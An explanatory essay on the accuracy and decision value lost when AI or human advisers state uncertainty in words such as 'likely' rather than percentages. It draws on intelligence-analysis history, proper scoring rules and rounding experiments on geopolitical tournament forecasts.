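# What is lost when AI systems express uncertainty in words instead of probabilities

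## What changes when an adviser says "likely" instead of "70 percent"?

An adviser who is unsure can give a verbal probability, such as "likely" or "almost certain", or a numerical probability, which is a stated chance between 0 and 100 percent. Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts have long had to choose between the two. Developers now face the same choice for AI advisers, which here means any AI systems whose answers a person or another program uses to make a decision. OpenAI, for example, instructs its models to avoid percentages. Much of the evidence on what is lost by using words comes from human advice, especially intelligence analysis, where the usual example of the danger is the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

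### "A fair chance"

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to land a brigade of Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. He asked for a review, and on February 3 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, told the secretary of defense that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs had privately agreed on a probability of about 30 percent. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds. The landing went ahead in April and collapsed within three days. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) counts 114 exiles killed and 1,189 captured.

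The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, write only that Kennedy "allegedly" read the phrase that way, and *Vague verbiage in forecasting* repeats a version in which the author had 25 percent in mind. The Chiefs had also encouraged the plan more plainly elsewhere in the memorandum, giving a "favorable assessment" of the odds of initial military success. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, the Chiefs had toned down the doubts of Gray's own committee before any reader saw them. They were also judging a landing at a different place, the port of Trinidad. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* records that the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs in March, that the Chiefs thought the new site worse though "feasible", and that Kennedy then postponed an air strike meant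 to destroy the rest of Castro's planes. Nobody can say that writing "30 percent" would have stopped the invasion, but it would have made it very hard to mistake odds against the plan for odds in its favour.

### Tying words to numbers

The CIA had the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

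Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give each phrase a number. They began with eleven phrases but soon gave up on them, because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and no phrase could have conveyed them to readers. Their next version started from the numbers and had five steps: "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50; "probably not" meant 30; and "almost certainly not" meant 7. Kent wanted to keep "possible", on its own, for matters on which nobody could quote odds. On this chart, the Chiefs' 30 percent would have been "probably not".

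Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted the scheme. They thought a writer on such speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and that a fixed vocabulary would impoverish the prose. Kent sided with the "mathematicians" but admitted that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary.

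*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, requires US intelligence agencies to express likelihood with one of two sets of seven terms. The calculations below use the midpoints in the last column, which are not part of the directive.

| Term | Alternative term | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 3% |
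| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% |

"Almost certain" covers a range of 4 percentage points, while "likely" covers 25. An analyst must therefore use "likely" for both a 56 percent chance, close to a coin toss, and a 79 percent chance, close to four to one.

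### Bins

Friedman and colleagues sort the common ways of expressing uncertainty by how many bins, or ranges of probability, they divide the scale into. Phrases such as "we assess" or "I think" make about two, since a reader can infer little more than that the speaker finds the claim more likely true than false. In 2002, for example, American intelligence officials wrote, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical weapons, without giving odds. Low, medium and high confidence make three bins, the official terms make seven, and whole percentages from 0 to 100 make 101.

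One can compare these scales by rounding each numerical forecast to a single value for its whole bin, usually the midpoint. The midpoint is a reasonable choice because a reader who knows only that a chance lies between 55 and 80 percent, with no reason to favour any part of that range, should act as if it were 67.5 percent.

| How the adviser speaks | Bins | 70% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
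| "We assess", "I think" | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Low, medium or high confidence | 3 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| ICD 203 terms | 7 | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| Whole percentages | 101 | 70% | 90% |

When probabilities are sorted into two or three bins, a 70 percent chance and a 90 percent chance become the same message. That matters only if the adviser could tell them apart. One intelligence textbook, quoted by Friedman and colleagues, says the difference between 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 comes down to "gut feeling". If that is right, rounding removes only noise, and it might even help by making overconfident advisers' forecasts less extreme. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

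### Scoring a probability

Such a test needs a measure of how good a probability is. The tournament used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a president will lose office by the end of the year. If the president goes, the forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the president stays, it scores (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen" without halving the sum, which doubles every score.)

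One forecast proves little, since a good forecaster can be unlucky. On average, though, the score behaves in a simple way. If the true chance of an event is q and the adviser states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures luck, which no adviser can remove, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong number. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, luck contributes 0.21. Rounding to the midpoint of "likely" adds only 0.0006, while rounding to the midpoint of "high confidence" adds 0.018 and makes the score about 8 percent worse. For an event with a true chance of 90 percent, luck contributes only 0.09, and rounding to 75 percent makes the score a quarter worse. Vague language therefore does more damage to the score of an adviser who has good reason to be nearly sure.

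Forecasters can earn a low Brier score through calibration and through resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 events given a 70 percent chance happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose it rains in a town on 50 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says "90 percent" on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them, then says "10 percent" on the other 50, and it rains on 5. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, and only these forecasts help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Mellers and colleagues describe their team's success in the tournament in similar terms, saying that it found ways to push its forecasts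 toward 1 for things that happened and toward 0 for things that did not.

Rounding can harm calibration or resolution. If the second forecaster's 90s and 10s become 75s and 25s, the wet days are still sorted from the dry ones, but it now rains on 90 percent of the days marked 75 percent. Harm to resolution is harder to spot. If an adviser uses "likely" for 100 events with a true chance of 60 percent and another 100 with a true chance of 75 percent, about 135 of the 200 will happen. That is 67.5 percent, the midpoint of the word's range, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong. Yet the user can no longer tell the safer bets from the riskier ones, and the average Brier score worsens from 0.214 to 0.219. An AI adviser whose words match the observed frequencies may therefore still be telling its users less than it could.

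### Probability and confidence

The three-bin scale above rests on a confusion between probability and confidence. Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, and confidence depends on the grounds for that probability, which ODNI says include the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. As Friedman and colleagues point out, most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and would do so with high confidence. An adviser who knows nothing about a lawsuit might also give the plaintiff 50 percent, but with very low confidence, because a single document could move the figure to 20 or 90. Someone who must act today needs the probability, and confidence helps in deciding whether to look for that document first.

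The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In practice, people conflate the two. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included a lexicon of probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or the evidence was weaker. An AI adviser that writes "I'm fairly confident" creates the same ambiguity.

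### Two kinds of loss

Replacing a number with a word can cause two kinds of loss. Rounding loss is the accuracy or decision value lost because one word covers many probabilities, even when the reader understands the word as the adviser meant it. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022), a review of the research, reports that a person's own stock of probability terms averages no more than ten, so some of this loss is hard to avoid in ordinary speech. Interpretation loss is the additional loss when the reader takes the word to mean a different probability from the one intended. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants to put a number on a vague phrase, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60. Some words are understood more consistently than others. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark),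 which reports a survey for the CIA, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions.

The two losses can differ greatly in size. If the Chiefs had expressed their 30 percent as "unlikely", a reader with the official table would have assumed 32.5 percent, adding 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. If Kennedy instead took "a fair chance" to mean 60 percent, as the median participant in that workshop did, the penalty would be 0.09, more than a hundred times as large, and nearly all of it would be interpretation loss.

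Interpretation loss and rounding loss also need different remedies. Printing the table beside the word can reduce interpretation loss but not rounding loss. Adding more terms reduces rounding loss by narrowing the range each term covers, but it gives readers more words to confuse, which is part of why Kent abandoned his list of eleven. A percentage can avoid both losses if the adviser has a number worth stating and the reader takes it at face value.

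## How does a less precise probability make a decision worse?

A forecast with a worse Brier score harms the person relying on it only if it changes what they do. Someone who would carry an umbrella at a 60 percent chance of rain would also carry it at 75 percent, so they lose nothing when a forecaster calls both "likely". To work out how much the lost accuracy harms someone, we need to know what they are choosing between and how bad each mistake would be for them.

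### The decision threshold

The standard model comes from weather forecasting. A firm can spend C on protection against an event, such as a flood, that would otherwise cost it L. If the event has probability p, the expected loss without protection is pL, so the firm should buy protection when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. This ratio, written c, is the decision threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the model to an AI system that must either send its answer to a human reviewer or release it. If a review costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, the system should send for review every answer that has more than a 20 percent chance of being faulty.

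The same reasoning covers any choice between two actions. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it on a dry day leaves her 2 units worse off than leaving it at home, and leaving it at home on a wet day leaves her 3 units worse off than taking it. Her threshold is the loss from needless action divided by the sum of the two losses, 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent. For the firm, needless protection wastes C and a missed flood costs an extra L − C. These add up to L, so the threshold is again C/L.

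The simple version assumes that protection always works and that the firm cares only about its average costs. If protection worked half the time, the threshold would double. If a flood would also bankrupt the firm, L should include the cost of bankruptcy, which lowers the threshold.

Now suppose the true chance is p but the reader believes it is r, because the adviser has rounded it. The reader chooses wrongly only if c lies between p and r, since otherwise both probabilities lead to the same action. To find the cost of a wrong choice, measure everything in units of L. Protection then costs c, going without it costs p on average, and the regret is the gap between them:

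regret = |p − c| if c lies between p and r, and 0 otherwise.

The size of the rounding error affects whether the reader makes a mistake, but not how much the reader loses by it, so it does not appear in this formula. With a threshold of 50 percent and a true chance of 49 percent, a reader who is told "51 percent" and a reader who is told "90 percent" both buy protection they should have done without, and both lose 1 percent of L. If the true chance is 70 percent, a reader who is told "90 percent" loses nothing. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) notes that the best action typically changes in jumps as the forecast changes.

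### From regret to the Brier score

Many people with different thresholds may read the same answer from an AI adviser, so it is useful to average the regret over them. The simplest assumption is that their thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 1. If r is greater than p, only readers with thresholds between p and r go wrong, and the average regret is

∫ (c − p) dc, from c = p to c = r, which equals (r − p)²/2.

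The answer is the same if r is less than p. Rounding p to r adds (p − r)² to a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score, so average regret is half the rise in the score times L. If vague language adds 0.01 to an adviser's score, the adviser's readers lose on average half a percent of what they have at stake.

We can use this to estimate the regret from any set of bins. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width w, and the reader treats each one as the midpoint. The squared distance from the midpoint is w²/12 on average and at most w²/4, for a forecast at the edge of the bin. The regret is half the squared distance, so it averages w²/24 and is at most w²/8.

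| Equal bins | Width of each | Average Brier rise | Greatest Brier rise | Average regret, % of L | Greatest regret, % of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 1.04 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 33.3 points | 0.0093 | 0.0278 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 14.3 points | 0.0017 | 0.0051 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The last column also averages over thresholds, but only for the forecast in the bin with the highest regret. With $10 million at stake, the average regret is about $104,000 for two bins, $46,000 for three, $8,500 for seven and $42 for whole percentages. Because regret depends on the square of the bin width, the first few added bins remove most of it, and going from two bins to seven cuts it by more than nine tenths.

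The seven official US terms lose more accuracy than seven equal bins because their ranges differ so much in width. For forecasts spread evenly between 1 and 99 percent, the terms add an average of 0.0033 to the Brier score, about twice the figure in the table, which amounts to a regret of 0.17 percent of L. "Likely" and "unlikely", each 25 points wide, account for four fifths of the increase. Real forecasts are not spread evenly, so the losses that Friedman and colleagues measured in the tournament may not match these figures.

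Some choices are a matter of degree, such as how many umbrellas a shopkeeper orders after hearing a rain forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes an idealised user who makes this kind of choice. The user picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The best choice is a = p, the precise probability. Acting on the rounded probability r instead lowers the expected payoff by exactly (p − r)², which is the full rise in the expected Brier score, without any averaging over thresholds. Any rounding error therefore leaves this user worse off on average, but only slightly if the error is small.

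### Why the average misleads

A firm with a single yes-or-no choice has one threshold, and its loss can be far from the average. Suppose flood protection costs $200,000 and would prevent a loss of $10 million, so it is worth buying only if the chance of a flood is above a threshold of 2 percent. The true chance is 1 percent. If the adviser says "1 percent", the firm goes without protection and accepts an expected loss of $100,000. If the adviser says "almost no chance", the official term for 1 to 5 percent, a reader who assumes the midpoint of 3 percent will buy the protection. The firm then spends $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000, which is $100,000 more than the protection is worth. The average loss over all thresholds, (p − r)²/2 times the $10 million at stake, is $2,000.

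Expected loss approximates the average loss over many similar decisions, even though each site either floods or doesn't. If 1,000 such sites each have a 1 percent chance of flooding, about 10 will flood, at a cost of $100 million. Protecting them all would cost $200 million. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that the policy with the higher expected value brings the higher total when forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes. Calibration over all cases together is not enough, because an adviser could still be too optimistic about the expensive sites and too pessimistic about the cheap ones.

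If the same protection cost $5 million, the threshold would be 50 percent. The firm would go without protection whether it heard "1 percent," "3 percent" or "I doubt it," so the words would serve as well as a number. Tammet and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated an AI system deciding which answers to send for review, using four formulas for combining probabilities from two independent sources. With a threshold of 50 percent, all four formulas led to the same decisions. With a threshold of 20 percent, the loss per decision, beyond the loss under perfect foresight, was 0.165 times the loss from a faulty answer for the correct formula and 0.182 times for a simple average of the two probabilities.

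For a reader whose threshold falls inside a bin, narrowing the bin reduces regret more slowly than it reduces the average over all thresholds. Regret is greatest when the threshold is at the bin's midpoint. The reader then takes the same action for every forecast in the bin, although half the forecasts lie on the wrong side of the threshold, at an average distance of w/4. The average regret is therefore w/8, which is proportional to the bin's width rather than its square. For "likely" and a threshold of 67.5 percent, it is 3.1 percent of L, twelve times the average over all thresholds. For "almost no chance" and a threshold of 3 percent, it is 0.5 percent of L, or $50,000 on a $10 million loss, which is 75 times the average. A narrow bin is less likely to contain a given reader's threshold, but it can still be expensive for a reader whose threshold it does contain.

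Gopalan and Hu report a similar gap for miscalibrated forecasts in general. They take the average distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and ask how large a loss it could cause in the decision it harms most. If the distance is 5 percentage points, the loss is between 0.25 percent and 10 percent of the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. It reaches 10 percent when an adviser always says "50 percent" about events that happen 55 percent of the time. A user offered an even-money bet may then take the losing side every time, and win 45 percent of the bets instead of 55 percent. The loss is close to 0.25 percent when the forecasts are spread across the whole scale and each is 5 points too high, because any one decision threshold then falls between the stated probability and the true one in only a few cases.

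### Differences hidden inside a word

The cases an adviser describes with the same phrase may bunch toward one end of its range, which adds a second source of loss. In the flood example, the reader assumed a 3 percent chance, the middle of the range. Suppose the adviser says "almost no chance" about 100 sites, of which 80 have a 1 percent chance of flooding and 20 have a 4 percent chance. The average is 1.6 percent. A firm that assumes 3 percent will protect all 100 sites and waste $100,000 at each of the 80 lower-risk sites, an average of $80,000 per site across all 100.

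A firm that had learned from experience that "almost no chance" means 1.6 percent on average would protect none of the 100 sites. That is the right choice for 80 of them, but at the other 20 the firm would accept an expected loss of $400,000 to save $200,000, a net loss of $200,000. Learning the average has halved the firm's loss, but it would need the probability for each site to know which 20 to protect.

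Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, divide regret in the same way. One part arises because the stated probability differs from the average for its group, and it disappears once the user corrects for the difference. The other part, which they call grouping regret, arises because cases with different true chances share one stated probability. Rounding loss is of this second kind when the reader knows the average. They prove that grouping regret, in units of L, cannot exceed

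½(√(V + d²) − d),

where V is the variance of the true chances within the group and d is the distance from the group's average to the threshold. For the 100 sites the limit is about $43,000 per site, so a loss of $40,000 is nearly as bad as that much variation can produce. For any given variance, the limit is highest when the group's average falls exactly on the threshold.

They also tested whether the usual measures of accuracy can predict such losses. They used six pretrained language models to detect hate speech in 14 datasets, with 11 thresholds between 1 and 99 percent. For each combination, they estimated the regret and then measured how much fine-tuning improved the decisions. Their estimate explained 83 percent of the variation in improvement, while the Brier score and the standard calibration measures each explained at most 20 percent. A Brier score can thus be a fair average over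 many users but a poor guide to any one of them.

### Scoring rules as weighted thresholds

Using the Brier score means assuming that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and other scores involve other assumptions. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected such rules to choices between two actions. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses from such choices, one for each threshold, and the rules differ only in the weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

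*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows how the sum works for the Brier score. Suppose every threshold has a weight of 2 and an adviser states a probability x. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold c below x has paid c for protection they did not need. Adding up 2c from 0 to x gives x², which is the Brier score in this case. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold c above x has gone without protection and is worse off by 1 − c. Adding up 2(1 − c) from x to 1 gives the Brier score for this case, (1 − x)².

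The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives each threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50 percent, 51 at 2 percent and about 1,000 at 0.1 percent. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this as an even spread of thresholds on the log-odds scale, so thresholds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 count roughly as much as those between 1 in 10 and even odds. The choice of score therefore changes the measured loss from rounding. Replacing 1 percent with 3 percent and replacing 51 percent with 53 percent both add 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but the expected logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, rises by 0.0092 in the first case and 0.0008 in the second.

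The official term "almost no chance" covers only 4 percentage points, but the odds at the top of its range are five times those at the bottom. The odds grow by only half across "roughly even chance", which covers 10 points. The terms for rare events are therefore the least precise on the list when measured by ratios. People who face disasters often care about ratios, because protection tends to cost a small fraction of what it protects.

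In Levinstein's example, a 1 percent chance of a house fire in the next year would justify paying a lot for insurance, but a 0.01 percent chance would not. The logarithmic score therefore suits the homeowner better than the Brier score, though not perfectly, since nobody's decisions depend on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. For rain, he thinks thresholds near the middle matter most, and he would give less weight to those near either end. The weights should also reflect the stakes, so a threshold that people seldom face should still count heavily if a lot of money depends on it.

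The choice of score can change which forecaster looks better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports two sets of real forecasts that the Brier and logarithmic scores rank in opposite orders, and finds no obvious reason to prefer one proper scoring rule in general. There is less reason to use either score when the decisions are known. For medical risk models, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes giving more weight to the thresholds that matter in the clinic. Developers of a general AI adviser know much less about their users' decisions, so the Brier score is a reasonable first estimate of the harm from vague words, though it will probably understate that harm in advice about rare events with serious consequences.

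### When rounding can help

If forecasts are calibrated, rounding them to words cannot help a rational user. A user who has the number can work out which word the adviser would have used and act as they would have on hearing it, so they lose no options by having the number, and sometimes gain a better one.

Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that one source of information serves every rational decision maker at least as well as another exactly when the second could be produced from the first by discarding information or adding noise. Rounding discards information, so a rounded probability never serves a rational decision maker better than the original. Blackwell also showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as flood or no flood, a source that is at least as good for every choice between two actions is at least as good for choices among any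 number of actions. The simple threshold model is therefore enough to establish the ranking. According to Pruss (2025), the more informative source also does at least as well under every proper scoring rule.

The argument applies only when the finer scale divides up the bins of the coarser one, as whole percentages divide up the official terms. Otherwise, a scale with more terms can be worse for some decisions. For example, low, medium and high confidence, read as three equal bins, have a boundary at 33.3 percent. Someone whose threshold for acting is that probability loses nothing by using these bins, but the official term "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent and so mixes cases that call for different actions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that two perfectly calibrated forecasters can likewise swap ranks when the scoring rule changes, because different rules reward different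 distinctions.

A user can take calibrated probabilities at face value. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who sees only calibrated forecasts can do no better than to act as if each one were the true chance.

If the forecasts are not calibrated, rounding can help. Suppose the distinction between 60 and 70 percent is only gut feeling, as the intelligence textbook claimed, and both groups of events happen 65 percent of the time. A reader with a threshold of 62 percent who hears "60 percent" will go without protection and lose 3 percent of L in expectation. Rounding both forecasts to 65 percent would have prevented the mistake.

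Vague wording can help more when the adviser is overconfident. If the adviser says "1 percent" about floods that have a 5 percent chance, the firm with a 2 percent threshold goes without protection. It then faces an expected loss of $500,000, when protection would have cost $200,000. If the adviser had said "almost no chance", the firm would have assumed 3 percent and bought the protection, lowering its expected cost by $300,000.

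Rounding is a crude way to correct overconfidence, though, because it moves some forecasts in the wrong direction. It lowers 99 percent to 97, but it also raises 60 percent to 67.5, which makes an overconfident forecast more extreme. Recalibration works better. It replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which events given that probability have happened in the past. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no other method that uses only the stated numbers, including any form of rounding, leads to better decisions on average. Recalibration requires a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. A user without such a record may still do better with the rounded figure than with the exact figure if the adviser is overconfident enough.

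## How much accuracy did tournament forecasts lose when they were rounded?

Friedman and colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to test whether rounding makes forecasts more or less accurate. The project took part in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. The data include 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015.

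IARPA asked, for example, whether a given candidate would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. It chose questions that mattered to policy, whether or not they suited statistical models. Participants answered online with percentages and could revise their answers until the question closed. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams and gave a random subset an hour of training on topics such as cognitive biases and base rates (how often similar events have happened). Each year it named the top 2 percent of participants "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead of the others in later years.

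### What rounding did to the scores

Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier score. If a forecast lay on the border between two bins, as 50 percent does when there are only two, they rounded it up or down at random. The official US terms do not cover 0 or 100 percent, so they counted 0 percent as "almost no chance" and 100 percent as "almost certain".

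Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If a coup happens, for example, everyone who gave it a low chance scores badly. The researchers therefore averaged each group's scores on each question and treated the 380 questions, rather than the 888,328 forecasts, as their observations. They then calculated the percentage by which rounding changed the group's score on each question. A rise from 0.160 to 0.200, for instance, is a change of 25 percent. The table gives the mean and median of these changes, and a positive figure means that rounding made the forecasts worse.

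| Group | Measure | Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Official seven terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | Mean | 0.153 | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| | Median | 0.121 | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained individuals | Mean | 0.189 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | Median | 0.162 | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained groups | Mean | 0.136 | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
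| | Median | 0.100 | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | Mean | 0.093 | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |
| | Median | 0.032 | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

Rounding made every group's forecasts less accurate on every scale. The losses are statistically significant except for two of the smallest, both with seven equal bins, which could be due to chance: the mean for all forecasters and the median for untrained individuals. The losses were largest on the two coarsest scales, which stand for phrases such as "we assess" and for levels of confidence. With the official terms, the typical loss was about 1 percent of the score, or nearly 2 percent for superforecasters.

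The official terms also show why it is useful to have both the mean and the median. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an earlier version of the study with 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) counted how often rounding made scores worse. It did so on 86 percent of the questions with two or three bins, on 72 percent with the official terms and on 68 percent with seven equal bins. The official terms worsened scores on more questions than the seven equal bins did, even though their average loss was smaller. Their narrow bins at the ends of the scale prevent some large losses, while their wide bins in the middle cause many small ones.

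The researchers also rounded each forecast to the average of the forecasts in its bin, to account for readers who have learned what forecasters usually mean by a word. In the 2015 version, this reduced the loss for most groups, but the remaining loss was still statistically significant.

### From percentages to money

The table's 562 percent figure for superforecasters can't be applied to their mean Brier score of 0.093. That would give a score of about 0.62 after rounding, but when every forecast becomes either 25 or 75 percent, the worst possible score, from being on the wrong side every time, is 0.75², or 0.5625.

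The average percentage change in forecast scores can differ greatly from the percentage change in the average score, so it is a mistake to treat one as the other. Suppose superforecasters give a 2 percent chance to an event that does not happen and a 60 percent chance to one that does. They score 0.0004 and 0.16, where lower is better. Rounding to two bins changes both scores to 0.0625. The first score rises by about 15,500 percent and the second falls by 61 percent, so the mean change is a rise of about 7,700 percent, even though the average score improves from 0.080 to 0.0625. A few questions on which superforecasters were almost certain and right can produce an enormous mean percentage change without much change in the scores.

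Medians are less sensitive to such questions. Multiplying a group's median score by its median percentage change gives a rough figure for the rise in the Brier score. For all forecasters, the rise is about 0.027 for two bins (0.121 × 22.1 percent), 0.009 for three bins and 0.001 for the official terms. If decision thresholds are spread evenly, average regret is half the rise in the score times the loss at stake. The next table applies this to a loss of $10 million.

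| Group | Two bins | Three bins | Official seven terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | $130,000 | $44,000 | $5,400 |
| Untrained individuals | $80,000 | $29,000 | $4,900 |
| Trained groups | $150,000 | $55,000 | $4,500 |
| Superforecasters | $230,000 | $88,000 | $2,700 |

These figures are approximate because the question with the median score may not be the one with the median change, and because medians leave out the rare questions on which rounding did the most harm or good. An exact figure would require the average change in the raw scores. The table is good enough to show the order of magnitude, but I would not rely on the differences within the last column.

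The gap between superforecasters and other people is smaller in dollars than in percentages. Two-bin language hurts superforecasters 37 times as much as untrained individuals by mean percentage, but only about three times as much by estimated regret. With the official terms, superforecasters may even lose slightly less than other people, because a small percentage of a very low score is tiny.

The estimated losses for two and three bins are close to the $104,000 and $46,000 that the formula gives for forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The official terms lose much less than the $17,000 the formula gives for them, because real forecasts bunch near the ends of the scale, where the official bins are only 4 points wide. In the tournament, 19 percent of forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent.

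Two-bin language can also hide disagreement among advisers and the reasons for it. In spring 2011, according to the 2015 version, the CIA told President Barack Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for a more explicit estimate, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 percent and another official said 95. Rounding to two bins would have turned both into 75 percent. Obama asked why the estimates differed, and Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him warier of circumstantial evidence.

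### Near-certain forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precision helps only with easy questions, such as whether a government will survive until next Tuesday. They divided the probability scale into seven equal bins and measured the loss of accuracy in each. The results are the same at both ends of the scale because a 10 percent chance that something happens is a 90 percent chance that it does not.

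| Original forecast | All: mean | All: median | Superforecasters: mean | Superforecasters: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Rounding made superforecasters less accurate across the whole probability scale, and most near 0 and 100 percent, where luck contributes little to the score. If an event has a 1 percent chance, rounding a correct forecast to 7.1 percent, the midpoint of the lowest bin, makes the expected score 38 percent worse.

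Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score. Overconfidence is the obvious explanation, since rounding makes forecasts of 0 or 100 percent less extreme.

But rounding can improve the median even when forecasts are calibrated. Suppose people give a 10 percent chance to events that happen one time in ten. Rounding the forecast to 7.1 percent improves the score on the nine questions where nothing happens, but worsens it on the tenth by more than the nine gains combined. Rounding then helps on the typical question but does harm on average, as in the top row of the table.

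The results under the logarithmic score are better evidence of overconfidence. Rounding extreme forecasts improved the scores of forecasters as a whole by 1.1 percent on average and 7.5 percent at the median. The researchers had already changed forecasts of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99, because a wrong forecast of 0 would receive an infinite penalty. Superforecasters still lost accuracy under this score, though their average loss at the extremes was not statistically significant.

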